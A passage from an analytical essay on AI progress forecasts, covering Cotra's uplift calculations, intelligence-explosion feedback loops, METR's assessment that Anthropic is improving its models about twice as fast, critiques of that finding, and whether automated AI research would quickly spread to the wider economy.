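Cotra used these ideas to estimate that doubling Anthropic's overall pace would take an uplift of about 10x. Each step of her estimate depends on a different assumption.

Cotra assumes that progress comes from better algorithms multiplied by more training compute, and that growth in training compute did not speed up. Algorithms then have to provide all of the extra speed. If they normally provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they normally provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She therefore puts the figure at perhaps 2.5x to 3x, and widens it to 2x to 3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

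How much faster algorithms must improve depends on their share of progress. By common estimates, algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold. Algorithms would then provide only 42% of progress and have to improve 3.4 times as fast to double the overall pace. Lifland and colleagues, however, credit AI with a 1.7x pace instead of 2x. If algorithms and compute contributed equally, algorithms would need to improve only 2.4 times as fast to reach that pace.

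Next, Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are equally important and have an elasticity of 1. Output then grows with the square root of labor, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption about research output | Labor needed for 2x faster algorithms | Labor needed for 3x faster algorithms |
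|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 2, equal weights | 3.3x | 6.1x |
| Elasticity 1, equal weights (Cotra) | 4x | 9x |
| Elasticity 0.83, equal weights | 4.5x | 12x |
| Elasticity 1, compute has two thirds of the weight | 8x | 27x |
| Elasticity 0.5, equal weights | unlimited | impossible |

The weight on compute matters more here than a moderate change in elasticity. An elasticity as low as 0.5 is hard to reconcile with AI having doubled overall progress, unless compute has a much smaller weight than labor or the company's experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

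Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns. A company that has been improving its algorithms faster for several months has also used up easy ideas faster. Its human workforce is growing at about the old rate, so AI uplift must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the uplift needed from 4–9x to about 10x.

Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year, the return to research is 1, and AI doubles the rate of improvement for six months. With equal weights, doubling the rate takes four times the labor at the start. After six months, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so research output has to rise another 1.7x to keep the same pace. That takes a further threefold increase in labor, or 12x in all. If AI had tripled the rate instead, the total would be 81x.

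The highest figure reported by Anthropic staff is the 12x in the October polls, which is far below 81x but fits the lower end of Cotra's range. If algorithms did improve three times as fast for that long, either the return to research is well above 1 or something other than AI labor caused much of the speedup.

The same reasoning can be used to go from uplift to progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that a 1.6x speedup in engineering was making AI progress only about 1.15x faster. If the 1.6x is treated as uplift for all research labor, Cotra's first two steps give 1.26x faster algorithms and 1.13x faster progress overall. This agreement shows only that the two estimates use similar assumptions, but both illustrate how much smaller the speedup in overall progress can be than the uplift to labor.

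### When AI progress speeds itself up

These formulas leave out the feedback loop behind a software-only singularity. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, divides this loop into three links. AI with a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a company more AI research labor, this labor increases the company's total research effort, and that effort produces AI with a still higher score. Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips.

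Progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI increases research effort by more than the next improvement requires. If doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes the next doubling take twice the effort, the better AI has to provide more than twice the effort. If it provides exactly twice, progress continues at a constant rate. If it provides less, progress slows down, though it may stay faster than before automation.

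Whitfill and Wu show that this condition depends heavily on the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing no matter how much labor AI provides. Progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1, meaning that percentage gains become easier as algorithms improve. They find a φ above 1 implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have started an intelligence explosion without AI. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition no longer depends on compute, and the loop accelerates whenever φ + λ is greater than 1.

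Researchers also interpret past progress differently depending on whether they count compute as an input. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measured research effort by the number of human researchers and found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. That would be enough for progress to accelerate, although the report names fixed compute as a major obstacle.

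Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, included compute and reached the opposite result. They put continuous yearly growth at about 1.1 for software, 0.85 for labor and 1.3 for compute. A rate of 1.1 means roughly tripling each year. With labor as the only input, the return to research is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.3. If compute gets two thirds of the weight and labor one third, the return is just under 1. If AI then increases only labor, the effective return is about 0.3, far below what acceleration requires.

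Cunningham and colleagues estimate directly how much research effort rises with each ECI point, so they don't have to choose an elasticity. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, sustaining an acceleration requires those points to more than double research effort, or raise it by more than about 15% per point. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points and reported uplift went from roughly nothing to 4x. That is about 9% per point, so they conclude that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

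Different assumptions could overturn this conclusion or strengthen it. With the higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But the 4x figure is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it measures labor alone. If compute matters as much as labor, four times the labor only doubles research effort, which is a gain of about 4% per point. However, the gain per point is an average over more than a year, and they think it has been rising, so a measurement of only the last few points could be much higher.

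METR's report led Davidson to revise his estimates for the three links by different amounts. He now thinks the link from capability to labor is much stronger than he had thought, because two years' worth of normal ECI progress brought a surprisingly large increase in research labor. He only slightly raised his estimate of how much research effort achieves. Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration should raise that estimate more, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

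The link from labor to total effort, where compute bottlenecks would appear, changed least. In the first version of his article, published on November 12, Davidson wrote that the doubling of progress ruled out strong bottleneck views. Six days later he wrote that it counted against only the most extreme ones. The weaker claim is right, because everything measured so far is compatible with a ceiling of six times today's speed. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before, but "far from inevitable".

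Full automation would speed up progress even if the feedback loop were too weak to make progress accelerate. Davidson's first version put this gain at 2x to 3x. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* used a range of 2x to 32x for software progress alone, with a median of 8x. Forecasters can therefore agree on the date of a SAR but disagree about whether TED-AI will follow within months or take several years.

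### Algorithms that work only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on model size, whereas all of these calculations treat it as a multiplier that is the same for small and large models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured the effect, they could account for a gain of less than 10x.

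Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, from an older design called the LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more compute. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The second major source was a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more training data. Measured in doublings of efficiency, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct through 2023. But the models in their experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation.

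If this pattern continues, a company with a fixed amount of training compute would find fewer useful improvements than the historical trend suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates from the paper's projections that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a fixed, modest scale. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer.

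Researchers may also need large experiments to recognize the best ideas. In a review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A million AI researchers who could run only small experiments might therefore overlook an advance as important as the Transformer, or find it and be unable to show that it was worth using.

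One reply in defense of a software-driven explosion, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because companies were building ever larger models. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that would help only with far more compute than they would soon have, or to perfect methods for a scale they would soon leave behind. If compute stopped growing, they could search for improvements at the scale they had. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such improvements exist.

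Forethought adds that larger scales might allow many more improvements than earlier ones did, so automated researchers who started with today's huge training runs could have more to discover than past progress would lead us to expect. The same finding can therefore make an explosion seem less likely, because progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, or more likely, because past progress is a worse guide to how much remains to be discovered. Most of the evidence concerns the first stage of training, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured how its gains depend on scale.

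The dependence on scale was one of Erdil's main reasons for expecting later dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in the following decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong" and said that if they failed, such an acceleration was about as likely as not. He expected explosive growth eventually, but only after AI had automated much of the economy and the extra output could pay for far more chips and data.

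Companies are not holding compute fixed; training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. While that growth continues, training at larger scales will keep making new algorithms worthwhile. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of superintelligence within months on existing chips than against forecasts of a SAR in 2027. It also matters more for forecasts that extend past the present spending boom, when compute growth may slow just as companies come to depend on it.

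## The acceleration measured at Anthropic and what it shows

Until November 2026, outsiders could judge whether AI was speeding up its own development only from public test scores, survey answers and whatever the companies chose to release. METR then published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data, which concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 that month mostly assume that this acceleration is real and that AI caused most of it. Critics have questioned both assumptions.

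### What METR examined and measured

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

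The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how sharply success rises with capability. Fitting this curve to many models and benchmarks at once puts them all on one scale. A model can then get a score even if it has taken only some of the tests, which matters because new models quickly outgrow old tests.

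According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public ones, so AECI and public ECI scores are not directly comparable. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first. For example, if scores rose 14 points a year before that date and 27 a year after it, the ratio would be about 1.9.

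METR found the same ratio. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about 2x, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

METR limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that are fairly easy to check. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But models that are improving twice as fast at debugging may not be improving twice as fast at choosing research directions.

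### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

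METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", and called this judgment substantially uncertain. Cotra, who took no part in METR's project and did not see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this attribution. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Readers can therefore check some of the evidence that progress sped up, but must largely trust METR's judgment about the cause and about whether progress could speed up further.

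Mowshowitz points out that the public case looks weaker than the one METR saw because some of the evidence is hidden. Still, seeing all of it might not convince everyone. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project judged a doubling likely. Mowshowitz has endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

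METR reviewed Anthropic's own account at the same time. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the speedup from AI at less than double ("not yet by a factor of 2"). The version METR read in private was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the speedup had passed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

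The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if it can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

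The figures Anthropic gave the public in August were less dramatic than those it kept private, perhaps because its safety policy gave it a reason not to report a doubling. This counts against dismissing the doubling as hype from a company about to sell shares. METR had already criticized the company's February report for, among other things, overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

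### From a doubled pace to a 1.7x pace driven by AI

The AI Futures Project's model predicts how much AI speeds up progress, so the team needed to separate AI's contribution from everything else. The calculation can be done with METR's two main numbers:

pace due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (measured pace − 1)

If the measured pace is 1.9x and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the pace due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues used this figure and put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The result depends heavily on both inputs. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the pace due to AI falls to 1.45x. If the measured pace was only 1.4x, an 80% share gives 1.3x, about the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026 before the report.

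METR's two numbers also cover slightly different periods, since the 1.9x is an average since October 2025 and the 80% refers to the acceleration at the time of the report. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the early part of the acceleration. Anthropic had made a similar claim in the spring about Mythos Preview, the model responsible for the largest jump. In a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company said it had interviewed the people who did the work and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, "not AI assistance". It added that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest for it to substantiate in public.

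If both Anthropic and METR are right, human discoveries started the acceleration and AI has kept it going. This is possible, since a company's progress normally slows again once it has used up a discovery. But readers can then infer little about the cause from a rising line on the chart, because human work and AI work would raise the scores in the same way.

### The methods that led to 2027

Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of their full model to date a SAR.

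| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labor uplift | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered for 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Full model, also filtered for 1.2x in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |

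The first method extrapolates AI's research taste. The group measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers and assumes that AI gains about three of them per year of progress at the 2025 pace, or six a year at twice that pace. If an AI matches the median researcher and a SAR has to be three standard deviations better, a level that about one researcher in 740 reaches, the AI would need six months at the doubled pace. The group's extrapolation gives July 2027, or September when it allows for uncertainty about the inputs. The extrapolation does not assume that progress will speed up further, so a reader who accepts the recent pace but doubts that the acceleration will compound still gets a date in 2027.

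This method's result depends heavily on how many standard deviations AI gains per year of 2025-style progress, which nobody has measured well. If the gain is only one and a half, those six months become twelve.

The labor method extrapolates the growth in the uplift that Anthropic's staff report, and gives the latest date, mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues suspect that an exponential curve is too conservative and that the staff may be too optimistic. These errors would push the date in opposite directions, but nobody knows which is larger.

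For the third method, the group used a graph from Anthropic of the percentage of its research and development tasks at each level of automation. Extrapolating the trend gives a SAR in late 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the same data and projected an AI that leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The main weakness of these extrapolations is that companies automate the easiest tasks first, so a line that rises steadily to 80% may flatten before it reaches 100%. By Amdahl's law, the remaining tasks would then limit the overall speed of research.

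AI sped up Anthropic's research very little while its models gained their first ECI points and a great deal while they gained the latest ones, so each point must add a larger percentage to uplift than the one before. In the fourth method, that percentage keeps rising at a steady rate, and a SAR arrives in December 2027 if the staff's self-reports are accurate. If AI instead gave no meaningful help until a year ago, a SAR arrives in July.

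Assuming that AI helped less in the past leads to an earlier date, because the current uplift is the same in both cases and a lower starting point means steeper growth. For anyone who accepts the 1.7x figure, evidence that AI was not very useful in 2025 is therefore a reason to expect a SAR sooner.

The fifth estimate comes from a toy model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software-only singularity happens. Lifland and colleagues infer that a SAR would then arrive sometime in 2027. Davidson does not consider such a singularity inevitable, so the 2027 date applies only if one happens and is little evidence of how likely that is.

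The last method uses the full August model with its assumptions unchanged. The model runs many simulations, each with different values for the things forecasters are unsure about. The group discarded every simulation in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. Half of the remaining simulations reach a SAR by February 2027. In the median remaining simulation, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September 2026, and further automation then makes the SAR arrive sooner.

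When the group also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later. With only the November filter applied, the remaining runs typically climb more steeply than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, and the May filter removes many of the steepest runs.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all of them use data from Anthropic, and several use the same estimate of the current pace or the same staff reports. If those inputs are too high, most of the dates in the table will be too early. The filtered model also relies on an extreme part of the old forecast, since fewer than 4% of the August runs had reached a speedup of at least 1.7x by November. If those runs reached it for the wrong reason, keeping only them will not correct the model.

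### Why the August forecast missed

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's inputs and its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their top candidates is the way the model treats coding by AIs that are close to being an AC. The group had concentrated on when AI would take over coding, but AIs that can do nearly all of a company's coding may already provide much of the benefit. If the model underestimates that benefit, it predicts the speedup too late even when its date for the AC is right.

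The other possibility is that the model was closer to the truth and the 1.7x is too high. Suppose a forecaster gave a pace that fast a 4% chance before reading METR's report. To move to 50%, she would have to think that METR was 24 times as likely to report this result if the pace was real as if it wasn't. If she thought it was only five times as likely, she should move to about 17%. Forecasters who changed their minds completely must either trust METR's measurement a great deal or have already had little trust in the August model.

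There was already some reason to distrust it, since Anthropic had published its estimate of at least 1.5x several weeks before METR's report. But Anthropic was describing itself, while METR had outsiders look at the data.

### Whether one company's index can mislead

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, because starting too low makes the later rise steeper. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the broader comparison would be less informative about Anthropic's true progress. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors.

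Much of the acceleration also appears only when the data include models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz allows that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's estimate with internal models included was about 1.7x in the documentation for an earlier model, and rose to 1.9x when the latest models were added. Several models above the old trend line are much better evidence of a lasting change than one, but the internal models' results are harder to check because nobody outside the company can test them.

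The choice of baseline period also matters. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. The best explanation for those three was that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a jump in capability and a trend two to three times as fast. These models began to appear in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period.

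An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a company's models improved at a steady rate from March 2024 until February 2025, then twice as fast until October. The average rate over the whole period is 1.4 times the starting rate. If later progress is 1.9 times that average, it is only about 1.35 times as fast as progress just before October. Anthropic's real trend may have been steadier than the one in this example. But Anthropic's policy is to compare the current pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate, which is a stricter test than comparing it with the average.

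Naam (2026), a technology writer, objects to relying on benchmarks at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. He converts ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. His central estimates for real work, based on the internal data, are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark-based horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's and 177 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

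METR's finding is about the rate of improvement, so the low level is weak evidence against it. A horizon of 12 minutes could still be doubling quickly. Slow growth is stronger evidence, but it was measured at other companies and on messier work than the tasks METR had in mind. Naam's critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. Naam could test the first suggestion if Anthropic published similar data, and he calls its failure to do so irresponsible.

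### Whether extra chips explain the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Cotra's calculation of the uplift that Anthropic's researchers must be getting from AI assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend, as did Tadepalli's earlier calculation. If it grew faster, researchers could have tested more ideas, and a smaller uplift from AI would be enough to explain the acceleration.

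He estimates that twice the normal amount of experiment compute would raise the overall pace by 1.24x with no change in AI uplift. In Greenblatt's formula, research output depends on compute to the power of 0.45, so doubling compute raises output 1.37x. If better algorithms provide two thirds of all progress, the overall gain is 1.24x. The same assumptions can be used to calculate how much uplift is needed at different levels of compute, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

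| Experiment compute | Uplift needed for a 1.4x pace | Uplift needed for a 2x pace | Uplift needed for a 3x pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 2.4x | 5.3x | 12x |
| Twice the trend | 1.3x | 3.0x | 7.1x |
| Four times the trend | none | 1.7x | 4.0x |

If experiment compute was as important as AI uplift, which is roughly what Tadepalli expects, a 2x pace would require about 2.8 times the trend level of compute and an uplift of 2.3x. The uplift of about 10x in Cotra's estimate is much harder to reconcile with what OpenAI's researchers would give up for better AI.

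METR's July note, by Thomas Kwa, puts normal compute growth at threefold a year, so experiment compute would have had to grow more than eightfold to reach 2.8 times the trend within a year. Anthropic's income was rising fast enough to make this conceivable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold at OpenAI. But revenue doesn't turn into chips immediately, and many of those chips are needed to serve customers. Anthropic could also have moved chips from other uses to experiments. Without the company's figures, an eightfold rise is possible but hard to call likely, while a sixfold rise, to twice the trend, seems more plausible.

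Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's experiment compute almost certainly increased at least somewhat, because a company should want more of it when its researchers become more productive. A researcher who can set up ten experiments a day gets more from extra chips than one who can set up two. He thinks it would be "crazy" if Anthropic had a large uplift and didn't buy more compute.

If Anthropic bought the extra chips because of AI uplift, some of the progress they made possible was an indirect effect of AI. That progress could reasonably be counted under METR's 80% if the question is what would have happened without AI, but it should not be counted if the question is whether AI can keep accelerating research without more chips. The AI Futures Project enters its 1.7x into a model that already includes growth in compute, so if a large part of the gain came from unusual growth in compute, the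 model overestimates AI's contribution and predicts a SAR too soon.

METR is better placed than its critics to judge this, since it saw data on training compute and headcount and interviewed the staff. It may have seen evidence that rules out a large rise in experiment compute. A public statement on whether experiment compute had stayed near its trend would have settled much of the dispute, but Tadepalli, writing in late November, had found no persuasive one from either METR or Anthropic.

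### How Google caught up

The research firm SemiAnalysis no longer considered Google DeepMind a leading developer, because people were leaving its reinforcement learning teams and it was using its chips badly. Tadepalli had agreed, largely because he expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. But Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Neon, did very well on benchmarks in the autumn of 2026. Tadepalli notes that Google's published results on automating its own research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

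If Anthropic had moved at twice the normal pace for six months, it should have gained about six months on a rival moving at the normal pace. In roughly that time, Google closed most of its gap with Anthropic in public models. Google must therefore have had either another source of rapid progress, such as its very large supply of chips, or more help from AI than its published results suggest.

Tadepalli grants that Google is probably still behind in internal models, which companies use for research. Followers also have an advantage, because they know which approaches succeeded and can hire people who worked on them. Google's return is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic did not speed up. It is better evidence that a company can improve very quickly for ordinary reasons, which makes it riskier to attribute a fast pace to AI.

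### When research taste lags behind

One variant of the AI Futures Project's model uses METR's measurement and still gives a later date for TED-AI. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates two kinds of research taste. The first is the ability to find small experiments whose results will hold up at full scale, which AI can practice because a larger run eventually shows whether it was right. The second is the ability to tell whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check and easier to fake.

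He lets the first kind improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, as the AI Futures Project does, but the second by only half a standard deviation. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029, twenty months later than the June 2027 date he gets when both improve by three. The lower rate is his own assumption and nobody has measured it, but using it doesn't require disputing anything METR found at Anthropic.

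## From automated AI research to other work and the wider economy

A SAR could arrive in 2027 without putting lawyers or accountants out of work in 2028. The AI might be superb at improving AI but take years to become as good at everything else, which would delay TED-AI. Or TED-AI might follow within months, but the economy might change slowly because firms, courts and hospitals take years to reorganize. Forecasters who agree on when AI research will be automated can therefore differ by decades on when other work will be automated and the wider economy will change.

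METR's report does little to settle that disagreement because METR measured progress toward automating AI research, not the jump from a SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as one more milestone of AI research, so anything that speeds up the research brings TED-AI closer. People who forecast late dates usually reject this assumption because they think the jump depends on things outside AI companies, such as data from other fields.

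The METR report should still move their dates a little. Suppose two forecasters read it and both raise their chance of a SAR by mid-2027 from 10% to 60%. Anna gives an 80% chance that TED-AI follows within six months of a SAR, and Ben gives 10%. Anna's chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 by this route rises 40 percentage points, from 8% to 48%, and Ben's rises five, from 1% to 6%, although they agree completely about what METR found.

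### Jobs without a clear test of success

AI companies can easily check much of their own research. They can measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, and a better score usually means a better model. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a lawyer handled a divorce well. The client may not know for years, and other lawyers may disagree about it.

Mathematics shows how much AI can do when answers are easy to check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) notes that AI struggled with high-school competitions in 2024 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need these abilities, because they only care that a training method works,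 even if no one understands why.

That is a good argument for an early SAR, but it also supports a longer wait for TED-AI. If AI masters research quickly because a computer can check the results, it should take longer to master jobs whose results a computer can't check.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered in his November podcast, thinks he left out most of the work of building AGI, which is turning a fuzzy goal into a metric that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Patel answers that researchers can already measure general ability in ways that don't depend on any one method. For example, they could test how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity.

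None of these metrics measures legal work, so Patel is relying on skills carrying over from one field to another. He has some evidence for this. Researchers invented the Transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for all kinds of work. But skills carry over unevenly. Patel concedes that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

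Erdil doesn't think AI research is an unusually easy job to automate. He thinks the job is full of messy details that people leave out when they describe it as writing code and reasoning about results. If he is right, a SAR will come late, but TED-AI should come soon afterward, because an AI that can handle the messy details of research can probably handle other office work too. A SAR in 2027 would therefore count heavily against this part of his case, but not against his arguments about data and computing power.

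### Data that AI has to gather in the world

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop. *Lab vs. Life*, Newman's analysis in Second Thoughts of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, uses this comparison to explain why progress in many fields may depend on real use. A car company has to test its cars on real roads to find out what goes wrong, and because mistakes can kill people, it can only expand each round of testing cautiously.

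Much of the knowledge AI would need for office work is also hard to obtain. Companies keep valuable knowledge secret, and privacy law protects much of the rest. Employees also know a great deal that nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late and which manager needs to hear bad news in person. To discover new things rather than learn what people already know, AI may need to run experiments on people or institutions, as in a drug trial or a change of economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to limit how quickly companies can expand such experiments.

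In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive within months, and that some drive acceptably after 20 hours of practice or less. Self-driving cars need much more experience because current AI is data-inefficient, meaning that it learns little from each example. The group sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient than people, or why it couldn't become more efficient than them. A more efficient learner might also learn a lot from the hundreds of millions of conversations ChatGPT has each day.

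This is a reasonable answer for driving, but less so for a drug trial. A trial takes years mainly because researchers must wait to see what the drug does to patients. A better learner might need fewer patients or choose a better drug to test, but the patients would not respond any sooner.

Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of text). The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic examples. AI researchers can do this work without expertise in any other field, so a SAR could presumably do it too. However, the study covers only learning from text that already exists or that a model can generate, so it doesn't show that filtering can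 supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Learning on the job

Patel was himself well known for arguing that automation would be delayed. In a June 2025 post, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get AI to help produce his show. The tasks, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, were short and used only language, and he rated the AI's work five out of ten. His main complaint was that it never got better. A human editor notices small mistakes and learns what the audience likes, while a model retains nothing from a session after it ends.

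He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. No student would ever learn to play, however good the notes became. He thought this was the main reason large companies weren't using AI to transform their work. He also thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

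Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

Kokotajlo replied that they disagreed less than it seemed. He expected something like the tax milestone in early 2028, and on-the-job learning by the end of that year instead of in 2032. He thought AI would by then be speeding up research, so a discovery that seemed several years away would arrive within months. *AI 2027* describes a clumsy intermediate stage in which companies retrain their models on recent experience weekly and eventually daily.

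Greenblatt shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for very large changes but questioned the diagnosis. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing whether something went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. AIs were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought AIs usually failed at long software tasks because they were confused or bad at acting independently, and that an inability to learn on the job was seldom the main limit.

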